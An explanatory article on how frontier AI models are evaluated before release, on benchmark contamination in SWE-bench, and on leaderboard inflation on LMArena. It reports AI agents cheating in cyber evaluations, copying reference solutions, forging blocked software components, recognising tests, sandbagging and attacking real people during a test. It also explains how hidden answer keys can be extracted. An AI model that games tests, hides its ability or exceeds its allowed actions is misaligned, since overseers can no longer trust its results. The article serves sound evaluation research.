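# Testing frontier AI models before release with hidden and regularly replaced evaluations

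## What pre-release testing is and how a review is carried out

Pre-release testing, also called pre-deployment evaluation, is the testing of an AI model before its developer offers it to the public. It mostly concerns frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable existing systems, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models and, for some releases, also let in outside evaluators. Two of these evaluators are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and CAISI, the US AI testing centre within NIST, the national standards institute. Private evaluators include METR, a US nonprofit that measures the length and complexity of the tasks AI agents can complete, and Apollo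 Research, which tests models for deception. AISI began evaluating models in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems, some before release and some after, by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

An outside tester's review is usually advisory, meaning that the developer decides what to do with the findings. A release gate, by contrast, is a rule that makes release, or its terms, depend on a test result. The AI Security Institute's reviews are advisory, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. The US framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Developers can, however, set gates for themselves. In a scheme described by the Frontier Model Forum,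 an industry body, a developer sets a threshold of dangerous capability. If a model crosses it, the developer adds protections, tests them, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

### Kinds of test

Evaluators may test what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or how it tends to behave. A common format for capability tests in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which evaluators hide a string of characters in a computer system and the model has to break in and find it. Capability tests measure baseline capability, meaning what a model can do at the time of testing with stated tools, prompts and computing budget.

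Safeguards are technical measures developers use to try to stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions, and a safeguard test is an attempt to get past them. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but for two models released six months apart, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat the safeguards of one as those of the other. Propensity tests concern behaviour that nobody asked for. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

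How an evaluator should interpret a result depends on what is being tested. If a model refuses to write attack code, its safeguards have worked, but a capability test is meant to measure whether the model could have written the code, and the refusal leaves that unknown.

Tests also differ in who has seen the questions. Anyone can download a public test, so its questions and answers may end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators call this contamination, and a contaminated model may score higher than it would on unseen problems. A semi-private test is unpublished, but a few outside parties may have seen it. Evaluators keep the questions and answers of a held-out test from both developers and the public. A government restricts classified tests by law to people with security clearance, usually because the questions contain dangerous information. Outsiders cannot search a secret test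 for faulty questions or repeat the result, as they can with a public one, so they have to take the evaluator's word. Secrecy also does not prevent saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them.

### The steps of a review

A review starts with choosing a model and a checkpoint, which is a saved version of that model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for models likely to match or surpass the state of the art, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide, according to its October 2024 report *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The developer then supplies a checkpoint. An early checkpoint gives evaluators more time but is less similar to the model the public will get. AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model, but says it is an open question how similar the proxy must be to the final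 product.

The developer largely controls the terms of the evaluator's access to the model. In the most basic form, the evaluator sends and receives text through the ordinary programming interface, with the same filters that apply to customers. The developer can switch those filters off or offer a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. It can also show the evaluator the model's raw reasoning (the "chain of thought", which the model writes out before its answer) or allow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the evaluator chooses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls all access that consists of sending queries and reading outputs "black-box", even if the model is helpful-only. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the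 probabilities of possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the internal activations and the ability to fine-tune.

AISI asks for the helpful-only version of a model as well as the one due for release, safeguards it can turn on and off, and the ability to fine-tune the model. It also wants to talk regularly with the developer's engineers and see the developer's own results. Without this access, an evaluator may miss a dangerous ability, which is called a false negative. Seeing the model's raw reasoning helps evaluators detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In 2025, OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator of GPT-5 a helpful-only or base model, the deepest access it provided, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists options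 for deeper access, including fine-tuning without safety checks.

Evaluators also need to protect their held-out questions. Questions sent through a developer's interface arrive on the developer's servers, and they stay held out only if the developer does not keep them. AISI therefore asks for guarantees against logging. OpenAI provides what it calls zero-data retention "where needed", according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

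Once evaluators have access to a model, they begin elicitation, which is the work of getting the model to show its full ability. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, fine-tune the model, break its safeguards and build a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in steps. Elicitation can raise scores substantially. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold. Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. AISI avoids this by using separate sets of tasks for development and testing.

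Evaluators then run each task several times, because a model's output varies between attempts. AISI usually runs each task ten times. A common measure is Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts. Pass@1 is its average success rate on a single attempt. Pass@10 suits tasks such as finding a flag, where an attacker could tell immediately whether an attempt had worked and try again if it hadn't. Evaluators also cap each attempt, often with a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write. A higher cap can lead to a higher score.

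Evaluators read transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did, because a score alone does not show why the model failed. The AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each made ten attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts, which would have looked like inability from the pass rate alone. It typed its refusals into the tool meant for submitting answers, and called that tool some 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had never tried.

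Finally, the evaluators report to the developer, ideally early enough for it to act on the findings before release. In an advisory review, the developer decides whether to release the model, whatever the report contains. OpenAI's contracts with private assessors treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require the assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The company describes the approval as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Governments also withhold some material. AISI, for example, does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks.

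Evaluators have little time for nearly all of these steps. AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers of testing. Light, automated testing takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Standard testing, which adds some manual work and expert probing, takes another one to two weeks. The deepest tier, which can include experiments with human participants, takes several weeks. Worrying results at one tier trigger the next. Developers have often allowed less time than this plan requires. The longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 was between two and three weeks, and Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's estimates, that is enough time to run the automated tests, but not to check and write up the results. AISI therefore designs and reviews its experiments and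 drafts the report's format before it gets access to the model, so that mainly elicitation and the test runs remain to be done during the access period.

### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

In late 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) tested a version of OpenAI's o1 before release. The methods are now two years old, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) documented them in unusual detail.

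Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a development set of tasks and checked the results for signs that something other than ability was limiting the model's performance. They adjusted the prompts and software, then ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they fixed what they could on the development tasks and ran everything again. For most tasks, o1 worked as an agent in a simple loop. The software sent it the task description, the available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in an isolated virtual computer and added the output to the record. On the US cyber tasks, an attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or had produced 100 messages.

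The American team used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The British team used 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private. It used both kinds because public tasks come with records of how human competitors performed, and private ones are less likely to be in the training data. Both teams gave the models ten attempts at each task.

| Test | Measure | o1 | Best comparison model |
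|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US), 40 tasks | Pass@10 | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber tasks, technical non-expert level | Pass@10 | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber tasks, apprentice level, 13 tasks | Pass@10 | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench (US), 9 machine-learning tasks | Average score, where 100% is the best human result | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering tasks | Pass@1 | 50% | 67% |

The apprentice-level row has two figures for o1 because the institutes printed 46% in their summary and 36% in the detailed results. The lower figure is also o1's score on apprentice-level vulnerability discovery alone, so the institutes might have confused the two scores. On either figure, o1 did no better than the strongest comparison model, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

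On Cybench, o1 stood out by solving every task that any comparison model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three of the ten, and the last only once, so a single run per task could easily have missed part of its lead. Specialists from the institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

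In biology, the American team gave o1 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work and found that the test conditions affected the results. o1 was significantly better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences with programming tools than without them. When the team removed the answer options from some of these questions, scores generally fell, partly because o1 gave answers such as 380 where the key had 379. AISI did not publish its biology findings.

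The institutes described several limits to their findings. They had tested an early version that had faults in how it called tools and formatted its output, and that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. They had also spent far less on each task than a human doing the same work would have cost, so the scores might understate what a determined user could achieve. AISI had tried only one agent design on the cyber tasks and declined to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities. The institutes also wrote that no one should read the results as an indication of whether a system is safe or fit for release. OpenAI received the initial findings before it released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the public report followed on 18 December.

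### How access and methods have changed

Evaluators now have more common ground than they had in 2024. In July 2026 the institutes of nine countries and the European Union met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance. In it, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) asks evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, check whether a test is saturated, and consider keeping questions or answers private. The guidance also settles whether rival models should get identical treatment, which the o1 testers had been uneasy about. Every model must be scored the same way, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do.

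AISI's own practice has changed more than the guidance. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's running list of posts, records larger computing budgets, software for analysing transcripts in bulk, and tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating means reaching a test's goal by an action that the test's rules forbid or its scope excludes. It can make a raw count of successes overstate a model's capability, while refusals can make the count understate it.

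Models have also become better at recognising tests, which is known as evaluation awareness. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its staff from inside a sealed test environment. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere, and its chain of thought will not always show that it recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need white-box access. Evaluation software may also be at risk. *Evaluation Awareness*, an IAPS policy paper, points out that developers had used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the software for the models' own evaluations, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity for sabotage.

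Testing itself has become dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation activity around the end of September, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

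Access has not improved enough to meet these demands. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers say they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Several groups often share one connection with a cap on its use, so they can't do large numbers of runs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that testing just before release is too late anyway, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

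An evaluator can also lose access altogether. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not be able to test the two companies' new models, the second such case in a month for Anthropic. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI had no right to see a model, despite its three years of experience and one of the largest evaluation teams in the world.

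### Why developers and outsiders both test

Developers know their own systems, can test throughout training, and have computing power that few others can match. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. Few outside groups could have run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it, asked outsiders to criticise the method, and changed the procedure in response to some of their advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the industry's position that outside assessments complement internal ones and cannot replace them.

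The main argument for using outside evaluators is that a company that wants to release a model has reasons to stop testing once its results are reassuring, and can choose which runs to publish. Outside evaluators also bring different methods and choose which risks to examine, and those in government can draw on intelligence about real attackers. But they are only partly independent. OpenAI offers to pay all its private assessors, whatever they find, and developers give access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios, "You have to stay on their good side."

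Two problems remain whoever does the testing. First, tests become less useful with use, because questions leak into training data, developers learn what scores well, and models reach the top of the scale. Replacements are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cyber test would require buying undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Second, even a valid score on a new, well-made test supports only some conclusions. If a model solves a task within the rules, that checkpoint could do it with the tools, prompts and budget it had. A failure may mean that the task is beyond the model, or that the evaluators allowed too little time, used a poor harness or tested a version that refused to try.

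## SWE-bench Verified: how a public coding test lost its value

SWE-bench Verified is a public test of 500 software engineering tasks taken from real open-source projects. OpenAI created it in August 2024, and scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, because many of the hardest tasks were faulty and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

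### What the test asks

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. It consists of problems that users reported and programmers later fixed in 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. For each task, a model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. It does not see the tests that will grade its work. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The reference solution, or "gold patch", is the fix that the project's programmers made, so it was on GitHub before the benchmark existed.

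Some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. To make the Verified version, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a newer coding test, says the result became the "de facto industry leaderboard". SWE-bench Verified also mattered for safety, because OpenAI tracks models' ability to do software engineering on their own under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for managing severe risks.

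### Why OpenAI stopped using it

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from limitations in the models or flaws in the test, and published its findings on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. One task, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. The other 5.1% had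 miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole test. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calculates that the audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The test therefore had little room left to measure real improvement.

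Some models were passing tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from Django's release notes.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal details they could only have learned in training. GPT-5 was given the solutions, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Gemini reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID.

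This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks were affected or how much the exposure raised scores. A model that remembers the original repair can also pass unfair tests that a model working only from the description may fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory.

### What happened to the replacement

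OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 longer tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. The same questioning had revealed fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro about five months later, in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* noted that the best models' pass rate on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents under human supervision had identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers had identified 249 in a separate review. Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that required unstated details. Other tests passed incomplete repairs. OpenAI called for new tests written by experienced developers.

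Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tried to fix the test by repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642. More than half of the repairs mainly fixed the grading software or test environment. When they rewrote a task's description, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone.

They also found that a model could look up the answers during the test, even if it had not memorised them. One leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The revised test cuts off all internet access except the connection to the model. Some agents responded by forging software components that they could no longer download. The team now grades each repair in a fresh copy of the environment, where forgeries made outside the repair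 have no effect.

The repaired test is already close to saturation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of its tasks, failing only four. Even the 51 hardest tasks do not separate the top four systems. Dan and colleagues argue the test is still useful for comparing weaker or cheaper models, where scores vary more. They acknowledge that their precautions cannot prevent memorisation, since the original repairs were public before the models were trained.

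### How publication inflates a score

Developers try to keep test questions out of training data, usually by searching the data for matching text. How well this works depends on how the information got in.

| What is in the training data | Can a text search find it? |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of a question | Yes, if the developer searches that dataset for that test |
| A reworded or translated question | Rarely |
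| A discussion of the answer | Only if it quotes the text being searched for |
| Other tasks of the same form | No, because there is no shared text to match |

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a group of open-source models, describes a typical search. The developers checked their training documents for any run of eight words shared with 208 benchmarks, and removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. In the datasets for which they give figures, at most 0.026% of documents matched. The paper notes that this method misses paraphrases and translations.

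Developers can miss even exact copies of test material in their training data. The training data for the model Olmo 3 is public, so outsiders can check it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in that data. Olmo 3's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic, and they have since fixed the error.

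Near-copies are much harder to find, and training on them can greatly raise a model's score. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reworded the questions of GSM8k, a public test of primary-school arithmetic. For example, a question about ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became one about ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". When they trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on the reworded questions, its GSM8k score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, although a standard text search would not have found the copies.

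That case was extreme because the researchers deliberately trained the model on the test, but near-copies also get into ordinary training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of Olmo 3's data for reworded equivalents of test questions. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the questions in a set from the programming competition site CodeForces. They then tried the filtering methods that AI developers have published. The best method removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces near-copies. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces near-copies and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

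A better approach is to search the training data by meaning, then have a language model judge whether the closest matches pose the same problem. Yang and colleagues found that this worked much better than matching text, but most leading developers keep their training data private.

Text that discusses an answer can help a model even if it never states the question. For example, the Django release notes described a change to the software, and GPT-5.2 used that information to meet a requirement missing from the task description. A search for the task's wording would probably not have flagged the release notes.

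Finally, training on similar tasks can raise a model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on near-copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed four near-copies of each question in the first half into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than after training on clean data.

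Some of this improvement may be real learning. After training on near-copies of MBPP, Olmo 3 also improved on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%. In the first MuSR experiment, scores on a second reasoning test did not improve, which suggests that the model learned little beyond the form of MuSR, but this is weak evidence because it was close to guessing on that second test. Either way, when evaluators publish half of a test and keep the other half secret, practice on the public half can raise scores on the secret half.

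### GSM1k: a fresh copy of a public test

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data can write new questions of the same kind and see whether its score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, which had been public since 2021. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems. People wrote all of them without help from language models, at a cost of about $180,000.

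The largest drop was eight percentage points. The leading models of the time showed almost none.

| Model | GSM8k (public) | GSM1k (new) | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
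| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models did about as well on the new questions. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the old questions made no difference. The researchers favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of an inflated score, and they doubt that the company would have cleaned the data for that model alone. A drop in score also did not mean that a model had only memorized answers, since Microsoft's Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved half of the new problems.

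To test whether memorisation explained the drops, the team measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8k. Models more likely to generate it tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops despite a fairly low likelihood of generating the text. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual steps of reasoning, which may have leaked correct methods without revealing the questions. Developers can also inflate a score by keeping whichever version of a model does best on a public test, a problem that became prominent with Llama 4.

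The results depended partly on the prompt. With a different set of worked examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the drop for one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. Math-Shepherd's drop stayed above seven points with both prompts. A small drop measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence for or against contamination.

### Are the new questions simply harder?

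Jarmak describes how to apply the same method to coding. An evaluator gives a model the public test and a matched set of tasks that the model cannot have seen, keeping the tools, prompts and scoring the same. The estimate of inflation is then:

inflation gap = score on the public test − score on the matched test

Evaluators have to calculate the gap separately for each model, using repeated runs of both tests. The gap combines any effects of exposure to the public test, including memorised answers, familiarity with the projects and years of tuning against the test, so evaluators can't tell from it how much each contributed.

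Jarmak cites a gap of up to 16 percentage points, but that figure comes from TruthfulQA, a general-knowledge test about common misconceptions, and should not be used to correct coding scores. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) measured the gap in *Benchmark Inflation* by writing new questions to match one part of the test and giving both sets to 20 models. GPT-4, a leading model, scored 11 points lower on the new questions.

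Models may score lower on new questions because those questions are harder, which is a serious problem for the available evidence on coding. Prathifkumar and colleagues (2025), whose work Jarmak reviews, found that models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on tasks from other popular Python projects. They had not matched the difficulty of the individual tasks, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

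Matching new problems to old ones can make the objection less plausible. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues matched them on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier. When asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, people were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

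Another check uses models older than the public test, which cannot have trained on it. If they score the same on both sets, the sets are probably similar in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues found no significant difference for three such models, but for two of them the margin of error was seven or eight points, so the check could have missed a moderate difference. Old models may also be too weak for this check. GPT-2, one of the two models used for it on GSM1k, solved less than 1% of either set, which is little evidence of their relative difficulty.

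The better evidence from GSM1k is that models with similar scores on the old questions scored differently on the new ones. Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75% and 76% on GSM8k. On GSM1k, with the standard prompt, Llama lost six points and GPT-3.5 lost one. If the new questions had only been harder, both models should have lost about the same amount. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a change in the questions could have affected one model more than the other. Haimes and colleagues found that a trained classifier could tell 50 published GSM1k questions from GSM8k questions slightly better than chance, so the two sets matched closely but not perfectly.

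Matching is harder for coding. Jarmak's list of things evaluators have to match includes the programming language, project size, repair length and the effort needed to find the faulty code. Evaluators can instead use only tasks that became public after a model's training data ends. This rules out most memorisation, but models released at different times face different tasks, so their scores are harder to compare. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has experts write new tasks and keeps 76 of the 100 private. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes keeping an entire test secret until developers have submitted their final models. Publishing the test afterwards would let others check the questions and scoring, but each test could be used only once.

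## Llama 4 on LMArena: how repeated scoring inflates a result

A test can lose value even if its questions never reach the training data. If a developer scores many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, that result will be partly luck. The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, and LMArena, a public ranking of AI models by human votes.

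### How the ranking works

LMArena, now called Arena, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so developers can't simply memorise the test.

A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a positive strength, π, and assumes that model i beats model j with this probability:

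P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena estimates each model's strength by finding the values that best fit all the votes, then converts them to points. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties. Two models can be compared without meeting directly if they have opponents in common. The method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of each model's performance.

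### Llama 4 and its private variants

Meta's launch statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. Within days, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. The Decoder reported that this version fell to fifth after a correction for presentation style. The version Meta released ranked below several older models, and a post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it 32nd.

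Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) then showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* how much private testing had gone on. They sampled battles on the site from January to March 2025 and identified 43 unreleased Meta variants, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Developers could see the private scores and did not have to publish them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

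To measure the effect, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

The researchers also found that some developers received far more data from the site than others. Based on the battles their models took part in, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. Developers that test more variants receive more prompts, and some of those prompts are repeated later. For example, 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

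Such data can help a developer train for the test. The team trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the improvement seems specific to Arena-style prompts.

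### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter several variants if there was capacity. It objected that the training experiment was weak evidence about human votes because ArenaHard uses an AI judge. It also put the open models' share of battles at 40.9%, close to 38.6%, the sum of the researchers' separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models.

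The main disagreement was over the size of the inflation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It simulated identical entries instead in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, and found a negligible effect. Its public reply gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

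Arena's figure is a plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. If a model is evenly matched with its opponents, its score after 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical entries would score about 14 points too high on average. The scores of the two identical Cohere entries were within the margin of error, as Arena said, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that error.

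The larger gains come from real differences between variants. Arena argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if people will use the winning variant and if it is better at more than winning votes. Llama 4's experimental version was not the one people would use, and its fall under the style correction casts doubt on whether its advantage went beyond winning votes.

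Arena has since changed several rules:

- In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began marking scores as provisional if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes.
- In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" label replaced this rule for every model that had been tested anonymously before release.
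- By April 2026, developers that launched a model early on the site had to confirm in writing that it was identical to the one they would release, under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

These rules address luck and mislabelled models, but Arena has not adopted the critics' two main proposals, to publish every private score and to set a fixed limit on variants. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant. Arena also now has a financial interest in its relations with developers. By June 2026 it was earning an annualised $100 million from evaluations it sells to AI developers and other companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

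### How much luck adds to the best of k scores

The effect of luck is easiest to calculate for a test with right-or-wrong answers. Suppose a developer has k variants of a model, all equally able, and each would answer a proportion p of all possible questions correctly. The evaluator draws n questions at random. A variant's score will then vary around p with this standard deviation:

σ = √(p(1−p)/n)

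If n is reasonably large, each score is roughly p + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The best score is p plus σ times the largest of the k draws. On average, therefore:

inflation ≈ √(p(1−p)/n) × E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)]

For 27 draws, the expected maximum is about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If every variant's true accuracy p is 50% and the test has 100 questions, σ is 5 percentage points, so the best variant scores about 60%. With 2,000 questions, σ is 1.1 points and the inflation is about 2 points.

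This calculation models a right-or-wrong test, not Arena's votes, where a score also depends on the opponents. It also assumes that the variants' errors are independent, but versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

In tests for dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score. Reporting the worst of 27 results would then understate the model's ability by the same amount.

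### Why a hidden test leaks information

So far the variants have been fixed before any scoring. A developer that sees each score before making the next variant can inflate its result further, because each score reveals something about the hidden answers. Suppose the developer submits a list of answers to a test of n yes-or-no questions. If it changes one answer and the score rises, the new answer is correct; if the score falls, the old one was. With exact scores, n + 1 submissions reveal the whole answer key.

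A cruder method needs far fewer submissions. The developer submits k lists of random guesses, each of which scores slightly above or below 50% by chance. The developer reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so that all the lists are slightly better than chance on this test, and then takes a majority vote of the lists on each question. Each list beats 50% by only about 0.4/√n, but the final list beats it by about 0.32 × √(k/n) when k is much smaller than n.

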